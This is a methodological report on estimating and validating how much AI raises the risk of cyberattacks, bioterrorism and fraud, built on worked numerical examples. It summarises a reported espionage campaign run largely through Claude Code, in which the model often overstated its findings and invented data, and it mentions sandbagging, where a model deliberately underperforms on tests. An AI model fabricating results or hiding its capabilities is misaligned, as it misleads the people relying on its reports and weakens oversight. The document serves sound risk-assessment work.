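*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, describes how a Knight technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that server kept placing trades for customer orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades while processing 212 orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

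Knight had chances to limit the damage. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. No control compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

Srivastava and Sah write the expected loss as

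expected loss = P(fault) × P(harm, given the fault and the level of automation) × average loss when harm occurs

To isolate the effect of automation, an analyst changes only the middle factor. Srivastava and Sah set it at 0.9 for Knight, and at 0.15 for a hypothetical Knight with a rapid halt and human approval of unusual orders. The other two factors cancel, so the expected loss falls by 83% however likely the fault was. But that figure depends on the 0.15, which they assumed.

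They also try to calculate the probability of the fault from the loss. They take the loss as $440 million and the average loss as $500 million, their estimate of Knight's *maximum* exposure, and solve 440 = P × 0.9 × 500. This gives a probability of 98% each time Knight installed new software, or an impossible 102% with the SEC's loss figure of $460 million. The calculation is wrong because it treats the loss from one installation as an expected loss, which is an average over many. If only 1% of installations had a fault, the expected loss would be $4.5 million, but a loss of hundreds of millions could still happen.

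The formula also assumes that automation doesn't change the size of a loss. If Knight's loss built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million instead of $460 million. That reduction belongs in the last factor, severity, not the middle one. Srivastava and Sah list the effect of automation on severity as an open question. They also acknowledge that heavy automation may have discouraged testing, in which case it affected the first factor too.

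One incident can't settle any of this. An analyst would need records of faults that people caught in time, as in this invented example.

| | Fully automatic | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Software installations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Faults | 40 | 40 |
| Faults that caused a loss | 30 | 6 |

The loss counts alone, 30 with full automation and 6 with human approval, don't show whether automation caused more faults or let more of them through. The full records, which include faults that caused no loss, show that 2% of installations in each group had a fault, but that 75% of faults caused a loss with full automation and 15% did with human approval. Srivastava and Sah note that aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting such near misses, while reporting in healthcare AI and content moderation is less standardised.

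### AI's share of the work in a cyberattack

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The company estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and decided when to start breaking in, which stolen passwords to use and what data to take.

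Uplift depends on what the group would have achieved without AI, which the AI's share of the work doesn't measure. Suppose the group broke into five organisations with AI doing 85% of the work. It might have broken into four without AI, since it was well resourced and relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. The uplift would then be one break-in. If it would have broken into none without AI, the uplift would be five.

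The share also depends on whether it is measured in time or in important decisions. In one phase the company describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share of the time was roughly 4%. The operator's share of the important decisions would have been much larger. Some of Claude's work was also useless. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

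If the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people would otherwise have done all of that work themselves, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. That would be a large increase in attempts per actor in the four-factor formula. But without the AI, people might have skipped much of this work, or attacked fewer targets with more care.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the work. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, and can see only what people do with Claude. The estimate therefore leaves out any work the operators did elsewhere, which would make the AI's share look too high. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that cybersecurity critics were sceptical.

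Anthropic's 2026 report treats autonomy and harm as separate matters, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it describes. In one case, a single political hacker used AI throughout and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic judges that campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. This is more relevant to uplift than the share of the work done by AI, because it concerns the baseline, but it is expert judgement rather than measurement.

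The report presents its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse. A risk model that applied the success rate of 14 in 42 to every attacker would therefore probably overstate the risk.

### Patterns across many accounts

Larger collections of cases give a better picture of ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to develop malware, and only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a network.

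A modeller can use such counts to see where attackers seek help, as Rodriguez and colleagues used incident records to build the scenarios in their study of resource-intensive steps. But the counts don't show where AI helps most. Few people may ask how to move through a network because few get into one, but AI could still make a large difference to those who do.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

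Better detection could explain the entire rise. Suppose the company caught 100 low-risk and 50 higher-risk accounts in the first half, so that 33% were higher-risk. If it then became about two and a half times as good at finding higher-risk accounts, it would catch 127 of them and again 100 low-risk ones. The share would rise to 56% with no change in what attackers were doing. The 832 accounts are also a selected sample, because Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify.

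The score adds up points for the actor, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It doesn't estimate the probability of harm, so someone who builds working malware and never uses it can still score highly. Guru and colleagues designed it this way to find worrying cases before an attack succeeds.

### When waiting can test a model

A model's prediction can also be compared with later events, but for rare events this takes far too long. Righetti's model of an epidemic attack gives an annual chance of about 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with the system he imagines. If the chance stays the same every year, the probability of ten years without an attack is 98.5% at the lower figure and 90.4% at the higher one. Someone who initially found the two figures equally plausible would, after ten years without an attack, give the lower one a probability of only 52%. An attack-free period would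 have to last about 350 years to be 20 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one.

An attack would be much stronger evidence, but it would come only after the harm had happened. At least one attack in ten years is about 6.4 times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one, so after seeing one, the same person would give the higher figure a probability of 87%.

Testing is much faster when events are common. An analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of events, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, after waiting long enough that about nine events would be expected without AI. This assumes that events are independent and that the analyst knows the baseline rate.

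| Events per year without AI | Time needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 days |
| 10 | 11 months |
| 1 | 9 years |
| 0.0015 | 6,000 years |

Detecting a change in real records takes longer than this, because victims may discover an attack months later and because events come in clusters. If each criminal campaign hits 50 victims, 1,000 events a year amount to only 20 independent campaigns, and the wait to detect a doubling grows from three days to more than five months. That is still short enough to be useful, but the analyst also needs a comparison group to find out why the total doubled.

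### What years without an event can rule out

Even if an event has never happened, its absence limits how likely it can be. If the annual chance is p, the probability of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this a probability of at least 5% is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no event occurs in n years, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Fifty years without an event give an upper bound of about 6% a year. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years provides such a bound. The bound is loose, since ruling out an annual chance above 1% takes about 300 years without an attack, and ruling out one above 0.15% takes about 2,000.

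The calculation also assumes that the chance was the same every year, which is doubtful once AI has changed the activity. Suppose 50 years have passed without an attack, and capable AI has existed for only the last four. If AI changed nothing, all 50 years count and the bound is 6%. If the analyst makes no assumption about how AI changed the risk, only the last four years are evidence about the present, and the bound is 53%. (The 3 ÷ n rule is inaccurate for so few years.) Even four years may be too many, since the AI systems available at the start were much weaker than those at the end.

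An analyst can use the older years only by assuming how much AI has changed the annual chance of an attack. For example, if AI made an attack seven times as likely, the full 50 years give an upper bound of about 26% on the current annual chance. But the factor of seven is the uplift the analyst wanted to find.

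## Assumptions that can change the answer

When events are too rare to test a model against records, the model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. A wrong assumption can make a small effect of AI look like a near-tripling of the risk, or hide a large effect altogether. In most cases an analyst can work out how much a wrong assumption would change the result, and often in which direction.

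### Independence between steps

Multiplying the average success rates of several steps assumes that someone who passes one step is no more likely than anyone else to pass the next. This is usually false, because people differ in skill. Suppose half of all actors pass each of three steps with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. The average at each step is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a 12.5% chance of finishing. But 72.9% of the skilled half and 0.1% of the unskilled half finish, so the true chance is 36.5%.

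Now suppose AI raises the unskilled half's chance to 0.5 at each step and doesn't help the skilled half.

| Method | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the averages | 12.5% | 34.3% | 2.7 |
| Calculating each half separately | 36.5% | 42.7% | 1.17 |

Multiplying the averages exaggerates the effect because almost everyone who finishes without AI is skilled, and AI doesn't help them. If AI instead made the skilled half certain to pass every step, multiplying the averages would slightly understate the effect, giving a ratio of 1.33 when the true ratio is 1.37.

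Differences in skill have the opposite effect on the baseline when one of several routes is enough. With the same two halves and two alternative routes, the averages give a 75% chance that at least one route works, but the true chance is 59% because the people who fail on one route are mostly the same people who fail on the other.

One repair is to use conditional chances, which count only people who have passed the earlier steps. Without AI, these are 50%, 82% and 89%, and their product is the correct 36.5%. With AI, the first rises to 70%, but the other two fall to 76% and 81% because more unskilled people reach those steps. Few experts would think of this fall if asked how AI changes the third step. An analyst who raised the first chance to 70% and kept the other two unchanged would get a total of 51% and a risk ratio of 1.4.

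The other fix is to calculate separately for each group, as Righetti does for people with different levels of education. This works only to the extent that people in each group are alike, and people with the same degree can differ a great deal in skill.

Murray and colleagues suggest two ways to build dependence into a network of risk factors. If the analyst knows the common cause, such as the attacker's skill, they can add it as a variable that influences several steps. If not, they can use a copula to link the steps without changing the probability of each. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyberattack models for simplicity.

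A single problem with testing can also distort the evidence for many risk models. Testers may fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the AI model may deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Either way, every risk factor estimated from those tests will be too low. Suppose nine risk models rely on the same tests, and there is a 10% chance that this has happened. The probability that all nine estimates are too low is then 10%, whereas it would be one in a billion if each had an independent 10% chance of being too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other parameter if modellers included it.

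### A fixed number of attempts

Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed. If attempts instead rise in proportion to the chance of success, doubling that chance doubles the attempts as well, and successes quadruple. More generally, if attempts grow as the chance of success raised to a power k, then

ratio of successes = (ratio of success chances)^(1 + k)

With k = 0, the number of attempts is fixed, so doubling the chance of success doubles the number of successes. With k = 0.5, attempts also rise, and the same doubling multiplies successes by 2.8. There is little evidence about k for any dangerous activity, though it is probably higher for criminals seeking profit than for people with a single fixed aim. An analyst can at least run the model with several values of k and report how much the result changes.

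Righetti judged the higher rate of attempts with AI separately from laboratory success, so lowering his estimate of laboratory success doesn't change the rate of attempts. Anyone who lowers that estimate should also reconsider how many people try.

Attackers may also choose when to strike. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often per attempt.

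Suppose the chance of success on a given day is equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%, and the attacker strikes only when it is at least 60%. The attacker then strikes on a quarter of days and succeeds 70% of the time. If AI adds 20 percentage points to the chance on every day, the attacker strikes on half of all days and succeeds 80% of the time. The number of successes rises by a factor of 2.3, but the success rate per attempt rises by a factor of only 1.14. Someone who looked only at the success rate per attempt in incident records would miss most of the effect.

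### Opponents who adapt

Brown and Cox's main target is a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security has used for terrorism:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

This has nearly the same structure as the four-factor formula. The department's method came from the analysis of nuclear reactors, where the sources of danger don't react to the analysis. Brown and Cox dispute the claim in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the probability of a natural disaster or an engineering failure.

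In one example, defenders rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too likely to fail. The attacker then chooses the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker used it. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the defenders rank as most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would put the right attack at the top.

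Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still know things that the defenders don't. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. A success against an unprotected target kills a million people. The defenders can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker wants only to succeed, and may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. These assumptions give the expected deaths below.

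| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns whether B will work | Attacker learns this for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect heavily against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B and recommends heavy protection against it, but that defence is best only if the attacker learns nothing. When nobody knows what the attacker will learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case, which here is light protection against both plans.

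If an AI system supplied the missing information about whether plan B will work, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 60% to 72%, even though neither plan would become easier. An uplift trial that assigned each participant a plan would not detect this gain.

An attacker who can research both plans attacks less often than an uninformed one but does more harm overall. The fully informed attacker strikes 72% of the time and always succeeds, while the uninformed one always strikes and succeeds 60% of the time. Brown and Cox also write that the defenders' risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then sometimes calls off the attack. That is true only if risk means the number of attacks.

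A further example resembles the problem of skilled and unskilled actors. The numbers are invented.

| Attackers | Success with attack A | Success with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row would conclude that attack A is four times as dangerous. But each type of attacker does about twice as well with B, and A looks more successful only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. If better defences against A pushed everyone to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. (In real records, a rate based on 11 attacks would be weak evidence, but the reversal doesn't depend on the exact figure.)

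*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answers a letter from Ezell and Collins. Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work at a realistic scale. Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

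The letter also cited a US military forecasting programme with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that programme, which found that simple models could come close to the target by predicting that existing conditions would continue. Such models missed every new conflict. A forecast of AI misuse could also be accurate for years by predicting no change, and miss the change it was meant to detect.

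The counterexamples refute the claim that attacks can be treated like floods, but they don't show how often the formula misleads in practice. Defenders still need some estimate of which attacks to expect.

Other researchers try to derive that estimate by modelling the attacker's decision. Gregory Parnell, who co-wrote *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009), said in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* that treating an adversary's choices as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compared several methods on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It found that judging directly what an attacker will do is difficult, particularly when the attacker reacts to the defence.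 Modelling the attacker's decision helps by dividing that judgement into smaller ones. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) explores one such method.

Even a simple model of how criminals choose between frauds can change an uplift estimate. Suppose fraud X works 10% of the time and brings in $10,000 when it does, while fraud Y works 30% of the time and brings in $5,000. Criminals who want the highest average income choose Y, which averages $1,500 per attempt, compared with $1,000 for X. If AI doubles the success rate of X, its average rises to $2,000 and they switch. Their income per attempt, and their victims' losses, rise by a third. A model that kept them on Y would show no effect, while a test of X alone would show a doubling. The analyst doesn't know exactly what the criminals want or believe, so a fuller model would draw their goals and beliefs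 at random in each run and let the simulated criminals choose.

### Defenders who also have AI

Models that leave out how defenders respond, as SaferAI's do, will usually overestimate uplift. Clymer and colleagues show where such a response would enter their calculation. Defenders can use AI to reduce the damage from each successful attack or to make success less likely, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them.

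The harder problem is deciding whether the baseline, the world without the new model, includes the defenders' AI. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time when nobody has AI, 6% when only defenders have it, and 9% once attackers also get a new model. If the defenders use older systems that they would have had anyway, the baseline is 6% and the new model's uplift is three percentage points. If the defenders' improvement comes from the new model too, the baseline is 10% and the release has lowered the success rate by one point. The observed rate is 9% in both cases, so an analyst has to find out which systems the defenders use.

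The answer also depends on timing. Even if both sides get a model on the same day, an attacker can use a newly found flaw at once, while a company may need weeks to install the repair. An estimate of the long-run effect can therefore be close to zero, or even negative, and still leave out a dangerous period just after release. Averages over all defenders can also mislead, because a large bank will probably adopt AI defences sooner than a small business.

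### Actors who would have used another tool

Without the new model, many people would have used a different one, but using an internet-only comparison group in a trial means assuming they would have had no AI. Suppose 100 people attempt an activity with model M and 12 succeed. The next table shows what they would have done if M did not exist.

| Alternative to M | People | Chance of success | Successes |
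|---|---|---|---|
| A rival model | 60 | 11% | 6.6 |
| The internet alone | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Not trying | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 8.1 |

M adds 3.9 successes. A trial comparing M with the internet alone would give an estimate of seven, while a comparison with the rival model would give one. To get the right answer, an analyst has to estimate what share of people would have chosen each alternative if M were unavailable. Surveys of ordinary users may help a little, but people with harmful aims may choose differently and prefer, for instance, a model that keeps no records of their requests.

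The available alternatives also change over time. Murray and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing AI capabilities with trends in attacks track both the best open models and the best closed ones, because attackers can use the two kinds for different things.

When people can substitute one model for another, company reports can miss the effect of the whole market. If five companies offer equally capable models, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each company could correctly report an uplift near zero. Removing all five would leave everyone to rely on the internet. In the example, that would mean at least seven fewer successes per 100 people, even if nobody gave up trying.

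### A baseline that moves

Small increases from one model to the next compound. If five releases each raise the chance of success by 20% relative to the model before it, they multiply that chance by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, so a 4% chance becomes about 10%. A company that acts only when a model is at least 25% more dangerous than its predecessor would not act on any of these five releases.

Trials would be unlikely to detect the individual increases. By the earlier formula for trial size, detecting a rise from 4% to 4.8% takes about 10,300 people per group, while detecting the whole rise from 4% to 10% takes about 280. Five ordinary trials in a row could therefore show "no significant difference" while the risk more than doubled. Comparing every release with the same reference point, such as the situation before the first release, avoids this.

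But a fixed reference point becomes outdated, because the activity also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Clymer and colleagues note that other parts of a route to harm may become easier. Suppose people succeeded 4% of the time in 2022 and succeed 9% of the time with AI in 2026, but would have succeeded 6% of the time in 2026 without it because equipment became cheaper. The ratio is 2.25 with the 2022 baseline, but 1.5 with the correct 2026 baseline. If the activity had instead become harder, for instance because of better policing, the old baseline would make the ratio too low.

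Using recent records as the baseline creates a different error. Some of the recorded attackers will already have used AI, which makes the baseline too high and the estimated uplift too low. It is best to date every baseline, state how much AI use it includes, and re-estimate what the old reference group would achieve under present conditions.

### From the stand-in task to the real activity

To apply a trial's result to a real activity, an analyst has to assume that the differences between the two don't matter or that a correction accounts for them. It is easier to judge whether the trial's success rate is too high or too low for the real activity than whether the uplift is.

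| Difference | Likely error in the trial's success rate | Likely error in the trial's uplift |
|---|---|---|
| People: volunteers may be more or less able than real attackers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Motivation: volunteers can give up at little cost | Too low for determined attackers | Unknown |
| Time: a trial ends after hours or weeks | Too low | Either direction |
| Materials: the organisers supply them | Too high | Too high, unless AI also helps people obtain them |
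| Secrecy: volunteers don't have to hide | Too high | Probably too high, if attackers avoid AI services that keep records |

A trial's time limit can determine whether AI appears to have no effect or a very large one. Suppose everyone needs ten weeks to finish a task without AI and six weeks with it. In an eight-week trial, AI would raise the success rate from 0% to 100%. In a four-week trial, nobody in either group would succeed, and in a twelve-week trial, everyone in both groups would. All three results would be accurate for their time limits, but an attacker who has a year would succeed without AI, and using it would only let them finish four weeks sooner.

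Assumptions about the stages a trial didn't test can also change the answer. The next table starts from an invented trial in which AI raises success from 10% to 20%, then adds the untested stages under three different assumptions.

| Assumption about the untested stages | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trial result) | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
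| 25% of successful people pass them | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5 points | 2.0 |
| AI also raises that 25% to 40% | 2.5% | 8% | 5.5 points | 3.2 |
| Only 10% of those who needed AI in the trial pass them | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1 point | 1.4 |

The risk ratio carries over only if AI changes neither the difficulty of the later stages nor the average ability of the people who reach them. Even then, the risk difference shrinks. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning cancels out the lower ability of the extra people, which falls somewhere between the last two rows.

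Researchers can test some of these assumptions without involving the dangerous activity. They could give a random half of the participants twice as much time, or have a random half obtain ordinary materials themselves, and see whether the effect of AI changes. Fear of arrest and the wish to do harm are much harder to imitate, so an analyst can only report the result under several assumptions about them.

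### Missing routes and extreme losses

A model includes only the routes to harm that its builders thought of. Murray and colleagues explain that a model would normally have a *leak term*, a small probability that the outcome happens by a route the model leaves out. They set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not included every route.

A leak term, which covers the routes a model leaves out, matters most for uplift if AI is especially good at opening new routes. Suppose the routes in the model give a 5% chance of success without AI and 8% with it, a ratio of 1.6. If the leak term adds an independent chance of 0.5% without AI and 4% with it, the totals are 5.5% and 11.7%, and the ratio is 2.1. Analysts can't measure the chance of success on unknown routes, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to change a decision.

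Dividing a step into smaller parts doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. An expert who estimates the chance that a government's hackers get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed, by whatever means. If the analyst divides that step into specific methods, the estimate leaves out any method the analyst didn't list. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid dividing a step when doing so would introduce more error than it removes.

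The choice of scenarios can leave out even more. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues found 560 combinations of actor, target and type of attack, then narrowed them to a few based on historical data and plausibility. They admit that this favours familiar attacks. Experts had suggested newer possibilities, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-powered worm. The team argues that such attacks probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be reasonable for one year, but the argument is weaker for longer forecasts.

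For the same reason, a low estimate for one scenario doesn't mean that the total risk is low. Righetti's model leaves out anthrax and biological attacks by states, which he says need separate analysis. Murray and colleagues gave up some breadth to make their scenarios detailed enough, so their method does not yet produce a total risk that a regulator could compare with a limit.

An estimate can also miss AI's effect on rare but enormous losses, which SaferAI's method tends to underestimate. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, for an average of about $11 million. If AI makes the huge loss twice as likely, the average rises to about $21 million, but a typical attack still costs $1 million. An analyst who asked only about typical attacks would find no uplift in harm. A separate scenario for the extreme loss, with its probability estimated with and without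 AI, would reveal the change.

### Multiplying pessimistic assumptions

Clymer and colleagues handle the uncertainty in their uplift model's assumptions by choosing a pessimistic value for each one, so that the true risk is very unlikely to be higher than the estimate.

Multiplying cautious values can produce a very unlikely result. Suppose a model multiplies six factors, and each has a 5% chance of being more than three times its best estimate. Tripling all six estimates multiplies the result by 3⁶, or 729. But if the factors are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the true result has only a 5% chance of being more than about 15 times the result from the best estimates, and roughly a one in 36,000 chance of being more than 729 times it.

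The larger number is still a weak upper bound. It can be too low only if at least one of the six factors is above its limit, and the chance of that is at most six times 5%, or 30%, no matter how the factors depend on one another. An analyst who wants to guarantee 95% confidence without assuming independence needs higher limits, each with less than a 1% chance of being too low. That guarantee still wouldn't cover a route missing from the model, because raising the limits on the listed factors doesn't add the route.

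Pessimistic assumptions are also harder to choose for uplift than for total risk, because uplift is a difference. Raising the assumed chance of success without AI makes the activity look more dangerous but reduces what AI adds. Assuming a fixed number of attempts can also understate uplift. In the invented example at the start, attempts rose from 20 to 36 a year and the chance of success from 5% to 8%, which added 1.88 successes. Assuming 36 attempts both with and without AI gives an uplift of only 36 × 3%, or 1.08, even though 36 is the higher number. The analyst would need to assume about 63 attempts to reach 1.88, far more than occur with or without AI. If AI raised only the number of attempts, any fixed number would give an uplift of zero, and the analyst would have to exaggerate some other factor to compensate.

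A pessimistic bound is useful when it falls below the limit that matters. Suppose a regulator tolerates an annual chance of 1%, and an analyst doubles each of six factors to be pessimistic, which multiplies the result by 64. A central estimate of 0.01% becomes 0.64%, so the analyst can stop there. A central estimate of 0.1% becomes 6.4%, which doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

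Such bounds are also unsuitable for ranking risks. Doubling every factor multiplies the result of a six-factor model by 64 and that of a three-factor model by eight, so it inflates the six-factor result eight times more, only because that model divides the activity more finely. It is usually better to use realistic ranges for the factors, include the dependence between them, and apply caution once, by comparing a high percentile of the final result with the limit.

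## Which validation methods suit which models

After listing and varying a model's assumptions, an analyst still has to judge whether the model is good enough to use. The analyst generally can't check its predictions against the outcome first because, as Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) point out, people need predictions for quantities they can't yet observe. The right checks therefore depend on how much of the activity anyone can observe.

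| What researchers can observe | Example | Suitable checks | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole outcome, often | Fraud by text message | Comparing registered predictions with new records; a comparison group; recovery tests of the statistical method | Whether the match will last as AI and defences change |
| Only some steps | Making and releasing a pathogen | Trials of the observable steps; a harmless stand-in for several steps together; bounds and limiting cases | The other steps, and how they depend on the tested ones |
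| Nothing, so there is only judgement | How many people would attempt mass murder | Planted errors; independent reviewers; questions with known answers; comparing the total uncertainty with what the decision needs | Whether the judgement is true |

One model can contain more than one of these cases, as Righetti's model of an epidemic attack does, so it makes sense to choose checks for each factor separately. An excellent trial of one factor doesn't make up for a guess about another.

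Even when the whole outcome is observable, a match between a model's prediction and the records may not show what caused the outcome. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. But AI models keep improving while the crime figures change, so it would be hard to link a rise to one level of capability.

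### Experiments on a step and on the whole

Unlike a calculation, an experiment can contradict a model's inputs. Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises the chance of passing a step by 20 percentage points, and a large trial gives a 95% interval of 2 to 8 points. The model's estimate is then too high, at least for people and AI systems like those in the trial.

A stand-in for the whole activity can also test how the steps combine. The published results of the Active Site trial allow a small test of this. In the internet-only group, 18% of people succeeded at molecular cloning and 12% at virus production, which required succeeding at cell culture first. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 2.2% of the group would have completed all three core tasks. The same calculation for the AI group gives 2.9%.

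If success at the two tasks were unrelated, these rates would predict about four finishers among the 153 participants, and nine or more only about 2% of the time. Nine people finished, probably because the same able or persistent people succeeded at both tasks. Trials that tested cloning and virus production on different people could have given the same success rates without revealing this link.

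### Derivation as a test of logic

Analytical derivation can test a model in extreme cases where the right answer is obvious.

- If AI changes nothing at any step, the uplift has to be zero.
- If one necessary step is impossible, the chance of finishing has to be zero, however much AI helps elsewhere.
- If every step is certain, the number of successes has to equal the number of attempts.

The misprinted equation in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues fails a similar test, because it gives zero uplift even for an AI system that guarantees success. Checking bounds can catch other mistakes. For example, if every step has to succeed and one has a 20% chance, the chance for the whole chain can't be 25%.

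A formula can also check a Monte Carlo simulation. The invented fraud example had four independent lognormal factors, with middle values of 12 actors, 3 attempts, an 8% chance of success and $1 million of harm. For such factors, the median of the product is the product of the medians, which is $2.88 million. The mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ² is the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms. The ranges in the example give a σ² of 2.03 and a mean of $7.9 million, the same as the simulated mean.

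If the programmer had misread each 90% range as one standard deviation either side of the middle, the simulated median would still have been about $2.9 million, but the mean would have been about $45 million. Comparing only the medians would not have revealed the mistake.

Agreement between the formula and the simulation doesn't show that the inputs are true, because both methods use the same ones.

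### Recovering a planted effect

In a *recovery test*, researchers create artificial data with an effect of known size and check whether their method finds it. This is useful for methods that analyse incident records, because nobody knows the true effect in real records.

Suppose an analyst wants to test the comparison of text-message fraud with card copying. The artificial world starts with 1,000 message frauds and 400 cases of card copying a year. Both crimes would grow by 20% without AI, and AI adds another 30% to message fraud. The expected numbers after the release are therefore 1,560 and 480. In each run, the computer draws random numbers of crimes around these averages, and the analyst calculates

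estimated ratio = (message fraud after ÷ before) ÷ (card copying after ÷ before)

With the expected numbers, this is 1.56 ÷ 1.20 = 1.30, which is the planted effect. 95% of individual runs give an estimate between 11% and 52%. The analyst also calculates a 95% confidence interval in each run and counts how often it contains the planted effect.

The analyst then changes the artificial world to break the method's assumptions. The figures below come from standard approximations for many runs.

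| Artificial world | Planted effect | Typical estimate | Intervals that contain the planted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | +30% | +30% | 95% |
| AI has no effect | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Some criminals give up card copying, so it grows by only 10% | +30% | +42% | 81% |
| Crimes come in campaigns with ten victims each | +30% | +30% | 46% |

The method works in the first two worlds because they satisfy its assumptions. When criminals switch crimes, the estimate is too high. When crimes come in campaigns, the typical estimate is right but the intervals are much too narrow, because the method treats ten victims of one campaign as ten independent events.

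Someone who ran only the first two tests could truthfully report that the method recovers planted effects without knowing whether criminals really switch crimes or attack in campaigns. A recovery test shows under which conditions a method works, but checking whether those conditions hold requires real-world evidence.

### Comparing a simple model with a detailed one

Simulation can also show when a simple model is an adequate substitute for a detailed one. In the earlier example of defenders who adapt, attackers made 100 attempts a month with an initial 8% chance of success. A simple model keeps that chance fixed, while the detailed one reduces it by a tenth each month.

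| Period | Simple model | Detailed model | Excess in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 24 successes | 21.7 successes | 11% |
| One year | 96 successes | 57.4 successes | 67% |

The simple model may be good enough to forecast one quarter, but not a year. This conclusion holds only if real defenders improve about as fast as the simulated ones.

*Towards a probabilistic interpretation of validity for simulation models* examines when a successful test on a model justifies more confidence in the real system, and when one model can replace another in such tests. Both answers depend heavily on whether the models could be wrong for the same reason.

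Suppose an analyst thinks a model has a 50% chance of being right, and a second model gives the same answer. If the second model uses independent evidence and would match a wrong answer only 10% of the time, the probability that the first is right rises to 91%. If both models use the same doubtful input, they will give the same answer whether or not that input is true, so the probability stays at 50%. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods, such as their human and simulated experts, can agree and both be wrong.

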